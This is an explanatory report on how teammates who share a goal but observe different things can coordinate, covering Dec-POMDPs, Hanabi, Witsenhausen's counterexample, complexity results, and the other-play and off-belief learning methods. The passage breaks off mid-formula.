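# Coordination under asymmetric information: unfamiliar teammates who observe different things

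## The setting: unfamiliar teammates who observe different things

Coordination under asymmetric information is the problem a team faces when its members want the same outcome but have different information about the state of the task. For example, a nurse may know of an allergy that the surgeon has not read about, or one driver may see a cyclist whom the driver in the next lane cannot. Teams that have worked together for years cover such gaps with habits, such as a glance or a word that has a special meaning on their ward. People or machines that meet for the first time on the job have no such habits, so each has to act without being sure what the others know or how they will interpret its actions.

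*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several passers-by run to help. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training, and they do not all speak the same language. They share a goal but could still lose precious minutes. Stone and colleagues expected robots and software to face the same problem, for example when rescue robots from different countries arrive at the same earthquake site.

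This report covers teams whose members share a goal, so nobody gains by lying or holding back. Sharing a goal means that the members rank every outcome identically, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Wanting the same thing is not enough, since two people who each want the same prize for themselves have opposed interests, as Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Fully shared goals are rare among people but easy to arrange among machines, because one owner can give several agents the same objective.

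Research agendas on cooperation between AI systems have treated differing information in such teams as a real but fairly tractable problem. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) write in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that sufficient common interest and a means of communication easily overcome the problem of private information. They later qualify this, noting that even two individuals with identical interests and an unlimited channel need "common ground", the background knowledge that lets a listener interpret a message. Without any common ground, every signal is meaningless. Where no channel exists, the uninformed agent has to draw inferences from the other's actions. Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetry among seven risk factors for multi-agent systems. When agents share a goal, they attribute the asymmetry to limits on how much and how fast agents can communicate, but they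 expect the incentive to keep secrets to matter more than these limits as systems become more capable.

Hammond and colleagues also ran a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as American drivers do, and another to pull to the left under Indian rules. A vision model gave both the same description of each scene. Models without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The specialised models lacked only knowledge of each other's rule, which was enough to make them fail. The experiment doesn't show how often such clashes would arise in practice, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to follow conflicting rules.

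### The formal model

Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, it has M agents, numbered i = 1 to M, and these parts:

- A set of states S. The state s is everything about the task at a given moment that matters for what happens next, whether or not anyone can see it.
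- A set of actions Aᵢ for each agent. The choices of all agents at one step make up the joint action a.
- A transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′.
- One observation function per agent, Oᵢ(oᵢ | s, a), the probability that agent i receives observation oᵢ.
- One reward r(s, a), which the whole team shares.

Agent i has only its private history hᵢ, the record of what it has observed and done so far, and never receives s itself. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) maps that history to a probability for each next action. The team wants to maximise the expected total reward J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where π stands for all the agents' policies together and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

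The model is partially observable whenever an agent's observations leave some of the state hidden. Information is asymmetric only if the observation functions also give agents different information, since two agents could be blind to exactly the same thing. Whether the teammates know each other then starts to matter. Let τ be the full course of the task so far, including the hidden parts. Agent i's belief about τ is P(τ | hᵢ, π), where hᵢ is its private history and π is the policy that the team has followed. The belief depends on π because what a teammate's move reveals depends on when that teammate would have made it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the value of continuing from a private history is not well defined until we specify the policy that led to it. An agent has to guess that policy unless it trained with its teammates.

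### Where the difference comes from

Sometimes one role comes with information that the other lacks. Stone and colleagues describe a study by Stone and Kraus in which a "teacher" and a "learner" take turns at a slot machine with three arms. The teacher knows how well each arm pays on average. The learner doesn't know this, can pull only the two worse arms, and always picks whichever has paid best so far. Both see the result of every pull, so their information differs only in what the teacher knew at the start. The teacher can pull the best arm, or give up some payoff by pulling a worse one to show the learner what it pays. OvercookedV2, a cooking game discussed later, also includes a task for two cooks that was designed with asymmetric information.

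A different kind of knowledge gap arises when teammates see a situation from different positions. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pedestrian crossing a busy street in front of stopped traffic. A driver coming up from behind cannot see the pedestrian but can consider why the other cars have stopped. The drivers all have the same kind of eyes, so if two of them swapped places, each would see what the other had seen.

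Teammates can also differ in their senses, or observation modalities. If one rescue robot carries a heat camera and another a microphone, they receive different information even when standing in the same spot. Stone and colleagues warned that members of improvised teams would probably have different sensing abilities "that may not be fully known to one another". Not fully knowing what a teammate can sense is a more serious problem than the difference itself.

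The notation represents all of these cases the same way, as a set of unequal observation functions, but they can differ in whether each agent knows what its partner is able to observe. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes the common assumption that both agents know the game they are in. The game includes the observation functions, so each agent knows what kind of thing the other can see even when it does not know what the other has seen. The drivers are roughly in that position. The robot with the microphone may not know that its partner can detect heat, let alone that a heat reading would settle the question.

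### A game with a cat and a dog

A small game makes the cost of unfamiliarity exact. It simplifies one from *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. Bob sits behind a barrier and must name it. The team gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Before Bob answers, Alice does one of three things: she flashes a left light, flashes a right light, or removes the barrier so that Bob sees the animal. The lights are free and have no meaning of their own. Removing the barrier costs the team 5. (The original has a single bulb, and also lets either player quit for a small fixed reward, 1 for Alice or 0.5 for Bob.)

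Alice can use the lights in two sensible ways, and Bob can read them in two:

| | Bob reads left as "cat" | Bob reads left as "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice flashes left for a cat, right for a dog | +10 | −10 |
| Alice flashes left for a dog, right for a cat | −10 | +10 |
| Alice removes the barrier | +5 | +5 |

Partners who train together settle on one of the codes and score 10 every time. Neither code is better, so their choice is arbitrary. When an Alice and a Bob who each picked a code at random play together, their codes match half the time and they average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, the same as if Bob ignored the lights and guessed. Removing the barrier yields 10 − 5 = 5 with any Bob.

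If Alice thinks Bob shares her code with probability p, her expected value from flashing a light is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This exceeds 5 only when p is above three quarters, so she needs to be fairly confident about how Bob will read the light.

If Bob knows that Alice flashes left for a cat, a left flash raises his P(cat) from ½ to 1. If he thinks both codes are equally likely, P(cat) stays at ½ after the same flash. The light works only if the team has settled on a convention, a shared way of reading the signal. The open barrier provides grounded information, meaning that the environment reveals the animal and Bob can read it without knowing anything about Alice's policy.

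Hu and colleagues (2021) ran their original version with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to increase their reward. They trained ten pairs separately and then matched the Alice from each run with the Bob from every run. About half the combinations scored +10 and the other half −10. Each pair had learned one of the two best joint policies available, and the low scores came from matching an Alice who had learned one with a Bob who had learned the other.

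Training players independently does not cause this problem in chess or two-player poker. Bard and colleagues explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria are interchangeable, so each player can take its part from a different one and do no worse. In a cooperative game, players who take their parts from different solutions can end up with the worst possible score.

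Researchers have pursued four approaches. Alice and Bob could agree on a code before the task begins. They could use only signals that any stranger can read, which is the idea behind off-belief learning. Alice would then pay the 5. Bob could try to infer from Alice's actions what she knows and what she is likely to do. Or, if the game ran for several rounds, the two could develop a code as they played.

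### Two research problems about strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that works well with teammates it has never met and does not control. Stone and colleagues set it as a challenge in 2010 and proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents. The tester draws a task, draws a team from a pool of possible teammates that can do the task competently, and removes one member at random. Each candidate takes the vacant place in turn, and the tester records the team's score without retraining the other members. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

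*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agent has had no prior chance to coordinate with its teammates, it cannot change their policies, and they all share an objective. The survey treats partial observability as an optional complication that adds uncertainty to what the agent must represent, whereas this report treats it as central to the problem.

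In zero-shot coordination, the designer chooses the method that trains an agent rather than the agent itself. Hu and colleagues (2020) imagine several firms building self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody foresaw. The firms can agree on which learning rule to use but not on the policies it produces, and the cars must work together at first meeting with those policies fixed. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, make explicit earlier work's assumption that the parties can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for actions and observations. In the cat-and-dog game, this rules out an instruction such as "left means cat", because the two sides have no common name for the left light.

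Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can call for different behaviour in the same game. A Bob built for ad hoc teamwork may face an Alice who has always used the lights and always will. He can't make her remove the barrier, so his best hope is to learn her code, perhaps by watching her play with someone else. In zero-shot coordination, the designer chooses the method that produces both players, and a method that leads every Alice to remove the barrier guarantees a payoff of 5.

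Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues (2020) emphasise that, unlike in ad hoc teamwork, zero-shot agents get no sample of their partner's behaviour to learn from and need to do well only with partners that were also built to work with strangers. This second account is more useful for evaluating experiments because it implies that success on one problem may not carry over to the other. Wang and colleagues study a situation between the two, in which a designer controls several members of a team but not all, as when one company's cars share the road with another's.

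This research often reports a self-play score, which agents achieve with the partners they trained with, and a cross-play score, which they achieve with partners from separate training runs, usually of the same method. In the cat-and-dog game, agents that use the lights have a self-play score of 10 and an average cross-play score of 0, while agents that remove the barrier score 5 on both. A large gap between the two scores indicates that a team relies on conventions an outsider does not share.

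### Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, which Bard and colleagues proposed as a benchmark for AI. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. Every player therefore knows exactly which hands the others can see.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card placed, up to 25. On each turn a player does one of the following:

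- Give a hint, which means choosing another player and a colour or a rank and pointing out all of that player's cards that match. This uses up one of eight shared information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it does not fit on a stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the lives run out, or one round after someone draws the last card. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Some researchers let it keep its points, as Hu and colleagues (2020) did in their games with people, so scores from different papers are not always directly comparable.

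Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. The hint "this card is green" gives a player grounded information about the card's colour. If the team hints at a colour only when the card is ready to play, the player also learns that it is safe to play. With a partner who doesn't follow that rule, the same inference can lose the team a life.

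Hu and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents separately with the Simplified Action Decoder, at the time the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean that its partner should discard its first card, and the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second. The score with unfamiliar partners depended a good deal on training details. It rose to 17.65 when the researchers also had the agents predict whether each of their cards was playable, while the score with familiar partners hardly changed.

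Hu and colleagues regard cross-play as an easy proxy for tests with people, because agents that cannot work with agents from another training run of the same method are unlikely to work with anyone else. But success in cross-play does not guarantee success with other partners. In their 2021 paper, they tested agents trained with other-play, a method that shuffles the colours during training so that no colour can acquire a private meaning. These agents scored 21.77 in cross-play but only 8.55 with a bot trained on records of human games, about half of what the paper's best method scored with the same bot. Other-play agents from different runs tended to learn the same convention of signalling playable cards by rank, so they could understand one another, but the bot had learned its conventions from people.

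## The view that teams should agree beforehand how to use private information

Alice and Bob could avoid their trouble with the lights by talking before the game. If they agree that left means "cat", they score 10 every time, twice what Alice can guarantee by removing the barrier. On this view, whoever builds a team should do the same on a larger scale and write all the members' policies as one plan.

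Agreeing beforehand is practical because limits on sharing information usually apply only while the team is working. Two rovers on Mars may be unable to communicate for hours, but the same engineers can program both in advance. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) starts from the assumption that cooperating agents often cannot tell one another much during a task, but little stops them from sharing everything while they plan.

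Agreeing beforehand also has a mathematical justification, since the joint plans open to a team include everything its members could have done as strangers. The best joint plan is therefore never worse than the best plan for strangers. Agents who improve their policies one at a time can get stuck well short of the best joint plan. Suppose Alice flashes left for a cat and removes the barrier for a dog, while Bob answers "cat" to either light. They average ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. Alice can't improve this alone because Bob would answer "cat" to a right flash too, and Bob can't because Alice never flashes right. To reach 10, they would have to change both policies at once. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, call a plan that no agent can improve alone "person-by-person optimal" and note that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint plan.

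### The common-information approach

The best joint plan seems hard to find, because each agent's best action depends on how the others will interpret it and no agent sees everything. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) showed how to turn the task into a problem for a single decision-maker. In their model, agents follow a fixed protocol to copy some of what they have seen and done into a shared memory, and they keep the rest to themselves.

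1. Split the information. The common information Cₜ is everything in the shared memory at time t. Agent i's private information Lᵢ is its current observation plus whatever it remembers that is not in the shared memory.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees Cₜ and none of the private information.
3. Let the coordinator issue a prescription Γᵢ to each agent. A prescription is a complete table of instructions that gives an action for every value that Lᵢ could take. The agent looks up what it has actually seen and takes the action aᵢ = Γᵢ(Lᵢ).
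4. Keep a belief. The coordinator holds Πₜ, the probability of each combination of state and private information, given Cₜ and the prescriptions so far. When new data enters the shared memory, the coordinator updates Πₜ by Bayes' rule.
5. Solve by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the last step. At each belief, the coordinator picks the prescriptions that maximise the immediate reward plus the value of the belief that follows:

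Vₜ(Π) = max over (Γ₁, …, Γₙ) of E[ rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(Πₜ₊₁) | Πₜ = Π, Γ₁, …, Γₙ ]

The coordinator faces a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state, for which algorithms already exist. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every plan for the original team corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected result, and vice versa. They also prove that each agent can act optimally using Πₜ and Lᵢ, without consulting the rest of the shared record.

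In the cat-and-dog game, Alice has two possible observations and three actions, so the coordinator can give her 3² = 9 prescriptions. Bob has no private information, and his prescription is simply an answer. If Bob answers as well as he can each time, the nine prescriptions are worth the following:

| Alice's prescription | Number of versions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A different light for each animal | 2 | 10 |
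| A light for one animal, no barrier for the other | 4 | 7.5 |
| No barrier for either animal | 1 | 5 |
| The same light for both animals | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the coordinator tells Alice to signal left for a cat and right for a dog, and a left flash follows. The coordinator knows what it prescribed, so its probability of a cat rises from ½ to 1 and it tells Bob to answer "cat". Bob's inference still depends on Alice's policy, but that isn't a problem here because the coordinator chose the policy.

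The coordinator's calculations use only information that every agent has, so, as Mahajan and Mannan explain, each agent can run them separately and follow its own part of the result. The team therefore doesn't need an actual coordinator while it is acting.

The coordinator has to choose tables of instructions instead of actions. Each table states what an agent should do for each piece of private information it might have. The agents must all be able to work out the same plan, so the plan can depend only on what all of them know. If it named actions directly, the agents would ignore everything they had seen privately.

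Their worked example has two devices that share a radio channel. Each device holds at most one packet of data and cannot see whether the other has one. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and the other device stays silent. Both devices see who transmitted at the previous step and, if anyone did, whether the channel was busy. A prescription reduces to a choice between "transmit if you have a packet" and "stay silent", and the belief reduces to three probabilities: that the first device has a packet, that the second does, and that the channel is busy. Mahajan and Mannan solved the problem for several transmission costs. With a cost of 0.4 and a reward of 1 for each success, both devices should stay silent for two steps after finding the channel busy. Otherwise, the device more likely to have a packet should transmit if it has one, and the other should stay silent. If both are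 equally likely to have a packet, either may be assigned to transmit, but not both.

### How quickly the cost grows

The coordinator reduces the number of options to search whenever teammates share some information. Nayyar and colleagues give the example of two agents who both see one common bit, each see one private bit, and each choose between two actions. A policy must specify an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and a search through all pairs must check 16 × 16 = 256. The coordinator handles each value of the common bit separately. For each value, an agent has two possible private observations and two actions, so it has 2² = 4 prescriptions. That makes 16 pairs for each value and 32 in total.

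The number of prescriptions available to an agent is its number of actions raised to the power of its number of possible private observations, so it grows exponentially with the number of observations. An agent with three actions and ten possible observations has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 prescriptions. Two such agents have about 3.5 billion pairs of prescriptions, and the coordinator must in principle compare them all at every belief it might reach. A single agent who saw both observations would compare only nine pairs of actions.

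The number of possible prescriptions grows quickly when observations take longer to reach the shared memory. If an agent's observations arrive one step later, only its current observation is private. If they arrive two steps later, its last two observations are private, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 possible pairs and 3¹⁰⁰ prescriptions, a number with 48 digits.

Machine-learning researchers have therefore approximated the method. The best-known example is the Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster, Song and colleagues introduced in 2019 and tested on Hanabi. A Hanabi player's private information is the partner's hand, which can take millions of forms, so nobody could list the prescriptions. In place of the table, the researchers trained a neural network that takes the public belief and a possible hand and gives an action for that hand. They also simplified the belief by tracking each card separately.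 When someone acts, the players rule out the hands for which the network would have chosen a different action. The method outscored every earlier published program at two-player Hanabi. It also relied on a good deal of prior agreement, since the players shared the network and even the random numbers it used during training. The Simplified Action Decoder, whose separately trained agents did so badly with one another, is a later and simpler version.

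### What the complexity results establish

Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed in particular cases, but not in all. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; first presented at a conference in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman studied how hard the planning problem is in the worst case. They asked whether, given a Dec-POMDP, a number of steps T smaller than the number of states, and a target K, any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least K.

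For one agent who sees the whole state, the question is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For one agent who sees only part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can then solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but the known exact methods can take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents who see different things.

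NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time. A problem belongs to this class if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. For the team problem, the proof is a joint policy that reaches the target. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NEXP. Some problems in NEXP have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the team problem has none either. For the partly sighted single agent, Bernstein and colleagues could say only that a polynomial-time algorithm probably doesn't exist. They expect exact methods for teams to take doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential) in the worst case.

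The number of ways an agent can map its observations to actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that makes one of two observations at each step has 2⁵ = 32 possible histories after five steps, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign one of two actions to each history. After six steps, there are 64 possible histories and 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, ways to assign the actions.

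The proof also helps explain where the difficulty comes from. It uses a puzzle in which someone has to cover an enormous grid with square tiles, subject to rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. Bernstein and colleagues turned this into a game for two agents. The environment picks two positions on the grid at random and tells each agent only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its own position. The team loses a point if both agents received the same position and named different tiles, or if they received neighbouring positions and named tiles that may not touch. (There is also a fixed tile for the top left corner.) If the agents could compare positions, they would only need two tiles that fit together. Since neither knows the other's position, they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire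 grid.

In a Dec-MDP, the agents' observations taken together always reveal the whole state. In the conference version, Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for three or more agents by adding a third agent who sees everything and can do nothing. For two agents, they showed only that it was at least as hard as the single-agent problem with partial observations and no harder than NEXP. The 2002 journal version, with Robert Givan as an additional author, proved that it is NEXP-complete for two agents too. The problem can therefore be this hard even when two agents together see everything.

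These are worst-case results, and some real teams have easier problems. Goldman and Zilberstein consider two robots that have to meet on a grid. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other, affect its movements or change what it observes. In teams of this kind, an agent needs to remember only its present position and the time, which makes the problem NP-complete. That is still hard, but the policies are short enough to write down and check quickly. If there is only one meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each robot can plan its own quickest route, and the problem becomes P-complete. Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't help in general, though. Goldman and Zilberstein cite work by Rabinovich and colleagues showing that finding one for a Dec-MDP remains in the NEXP range.

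| Who sees what | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents see the whole state between them | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents see only part of the state between them | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents see the whole state between them, and none affects what happens to the others or what they observe | NP-complete |

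### What communication changes

If agents can share every observation instantly and without penalty, most of this difficulty goes away. All the information becomes common, so a prescription is just an action, and the agent with 59,049 prescriptions now chooses among three actions. If the pooled observations reveal the whole state, the team can plan as a single fully informed agent would, and Goldman and Zilberstein note that the problem is then P-complete. If part of the state stays hidden, the team can plan as a single partially informed agent would, which is harder but still short of NEXP. This analysis assumes that every agent takes in what the others send, which teams of language models that share everything do not always do, as a later section describes.

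Communication usually has drawbacks, such as using bandwidth, taking time or risking that a competitor overhears. Goldman and Zilberstein add a penalty for each message to the model and look for the best plan for acting and communicating. They assume that the agents' combined observations reveal the state and that whenever one agent starts an exchange, both send a message.

Their first result is that if all messages carry the same penalty, no language does better than one in which agents report what they observe. An agent never needs to send more than its latest observation, because the agents' latest observations together give the whole state. A commitment ("I'll go to the north site") or an instruction ("bring the tool here") can't improve on that, though it may make planning easier. The result fails if shorter messages carry a smaller penalty. A robot might then do better to send one of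 its two coordinates, or just its distance from a landmark.

They also prove that allowing messages that carry a penalty doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of the problems they classify. This is because the penalty could be so large that the best plan never uses messages, so a planner still has to solve the problem without communication. Even when the penalty is small enough for messages to be useful, the planner has to decide when each one is worth sending.

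Finally, Goldman and Zilberstein show how to rewrite any such problem with messages as one in which agents communicate only through their actions. They note that an action can change the world, gather information, or serve as a message by affecting what a teammate observes. For example, two robots could agree to meet at one site if the first sees the second at location A, and at another site if it doesn't. The second robot can then signal where to meet by going to location A or staying away from it.

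### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, showed in 1968 how much this kind of communication can matter. His problem has two agents, one number to control and no channel between them. The number starts at x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first agent sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁. The second sees the result through noise n, which is normal with standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂:

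x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + n

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The first agent's action u₁ can depend only on x₀, and the second's action u₂ only on y. They want to make this shared cost as small as possible:

J = k² E[u₁²] + E[x₂²]

The first agent therefore has perfect information but is penalized for every move, at a rate set by k, while the second has imperfect information but can move without penalty.

When a single agent with a full memory controls a linear system with normally distributed noise and squared costs, the best rule is linear: the action is a fixed multiple of the agent's best estimate of the state. It was natural to expect linear rules to be best for a team too. With the best pair of linear rules in the standard test case (k = 0.2, σ = 5), the first agent does very little. It shrinks x₀ by about 4%, and the second agent multiplies its reading by about 0.96. The cost is 0.96, nearly all of it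 from the noise in the second agent's reading.

Witsenhausen had the first agent move every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. These moves do little to bring the number closer to zero, which is supposedly the aim, but they are worthwhile because they give the second agent information. The second agent now has to distinguish only two possibilities, which are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, and it almost never confuses them. The first agent's moves add about 0.4042 to the team's total penalty, and the second agent's remaining error adds about 0.00002.

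Rules with more levels do even better, because the first agent doesn't have to move the number as far. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) recomputed the older costs and ran their own search, which reached 0.1736. Lee, Lau and Ho had already found a lower cost, about 0.1673, in 2001, and later searches have improved on it only slightly.

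| Pair of rules, for k = 0.2 and σ = 5 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rules | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two-level rule | 0.4043 |
| Lu and Li's search | 0.1736 |
| Best published searches | about 0.167 |

For other settings, the gap can be much larger. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) reports that rules that round the number to well-separated levels can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

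Nobody has found an exact formula for the best rules in the standard case, and work from the past two years suggests why. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, derived two linked equations that the agents' rules satisfy when neither agent can improve alone, and solved them numerically. They found that linear rules were best for some values of k and σ and nonlinear rules for others. In October 2026 Lu and Li proved exactly where the line falls. If σ is at most ½, linear rules are always best. For larger σ, they are best only when k is at least

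k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q is the solution between 0 and 1 of σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

At σ = 5 this gives k_c ≈ 1.98, so the standard case with k = 0.2 is well inside the nonlinear region. Lu and Li proved that the first agent's best rule there is not "tame", which rules out every staircase with finitely many steps and every formula made from finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. The agents therefore could not write down their ideal agreement in these terms, even though there are only two of them, each moves once, and the problem takes only a few lines of equations to state. Simple rules may still come arbitrarily close to optimal performance.

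### Teammates who have never met

Strangers, however, have had no chance to agree on anything. Running the coordinator's calculation separately doesn't solve this, because the calculation often has more than one best answer. In the cat-and-dog game, two codes are worth 10, and neither is better than the other. When the two radio devices are equally likely to have a packet, each could conclude that it is its own turn, and their packets would collide. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about treating a team as a single planner who picks joint actions. This reduction keeps the best achievable value but doesn't specify which of several equally good joint actions each agent will take its part from.

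The agents also need the same model of the task. Nayyar and colleagues take the transition and observation functions as given, and the coordinator's belief is only as accurate as those functions. Each agent must also be sure that the others are using the same ones. The plan must therefore rest on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. A later section considers what happens when common knowledge fails.

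A plan that gets more out of private information by giving actions special meanings also loses more when a teammate doesn't know those meanings, as Witsenhausen's problem shows. If the first agent uses the two-level rule but the second expects the best linear rule, the first agent's effort is wasted and the cost is about 1.37, compared with 0.96 if both had used the linear rules. If the second agent expects two levels but the first hardly moves the number, the cost is nearly 10.

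Defenders of prior agreement can reply that strangers don't need to have met if they follow the same standard, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road. Software has similar standards for messages. Goldman and Zilberstein mention KQML, a standard from the 1990s that specifies how agents may communicate. Their own result about observations strengthens this reply. If messages all cost the same and the agents' observations together reveal the state, a standard only has to specify how to report an observation. It doesn't need a code designed for each task, and the people who write it don't have to foresee what the agents will do with the information.

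The reply is weaker where agents cannot communicate directly and must interpret each other's actions. A standard then has to assign meanings to actions, and the actions differ from task to task. It also has to be the only standard in use. The American and Indian driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained each followed a good rule, but they usually blocked the road when paired.

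## The view that agents should rely only on signals a stranger can read

Strangers cannot agree on a code in advance, and often no standard covers their task. The twelve Hanabi agents that did so badly with one another were all good at the game, but each training run had produced its own arbitrary code. If arbitrary codes cause the failure, training that keeps them from forming should prevent it, so much of the research on zero-shot coordination tries to change how agents train.

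Hu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They receive the lever's reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers have a reward of 1, and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. Partners who train together settle on one of the nine and receive 1 every time. Strangers who both aim for one of the nine will match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out from the rules alone. Ordinary training would never lead them to choose it, because its reward is lower.

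### Other-play

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play, which relies on the symmetries of a task. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the task exactly as it was:

T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a)

r(φ(s), φ(a)) = r(s, a)

Oᵢ(φ(oᵢ) | φ(s), φ(a)) = Oᵢ(oᵢ | s, a)

Swapping two levers that each give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. In Hanabi, the five colours can be rearranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways without changing the rules. Rearranging the ranks would change them, because players must play a 1 before a 2.

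Ordinary training looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed accordingly. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. One agent might see the red cards as blue while its partner sees them as green. A hint at red then can't come to mean "discard your first card", since the two agents have no stable idea of red to attach the meaning to.

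The cat-and-dog game is symmetric under swapping the cat with the dog, provided that Bob's answers are swapped too. Any code for the lights therefore works under half of the relabellings and fails under the rest, so it averages 0, while removing the barrier scores 5 under all of them.

In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score of the Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 for the version that also predicts which cards are playable. Self-play scores stayed at about 24, so the agents played about as well with familiar partners as before. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The test was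 small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work for firms that each write their own version of an agreed method. Researchers usually test it by running one program several times with different random seeds, which is much easier. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this shortcut is misleading. They trained 22 versions of other-play on Yokai, a newer cooperative game, varying details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule. The 11 versions that learned to play competently averaged 4.85 points with agents from other versions and 4.89 with agents from their own. This is reassuring about other-play, but one team wrote all the versions by adjusting the same algorithm, and firms working separately from a written description could differ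 more.

### Off-belief learning

Shuffling labels doesn't remove every private code. One of the other-play agents in Hanabi used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well after the colours are shuffled. Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced off-belief learning, which addresses the inferences agents draw from each other's actions.

In ordinary training, an agent interprets its teammates' actions using the policy that the team is still learning. This reasoning is circular. Bob reads a left flash as "cat" because Alice flashes left for cats, and Alice does so because Bob reads it that way. Off-belief learning avoids this by fixing in advance the policy that agents use to interpret past actions. The designer chooses a base policy π₀, and the agents learn a new policy π₁, assuming that everyone has followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on.

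The usual choice for π₀ is to act at random. A random player is equally likely to take any action whatever it has seen, so its actions reveal nothing about its private information. Agent i is left with what Hu and colleagues call the grounded belief:

B(τ | hᵢ) = P(τ) ∏ₜ P(oᵢ,ₜ | τ) / Σ over τ′ of P(τ′) ∏ₜ P(oᵢ,ₜ | τ′)

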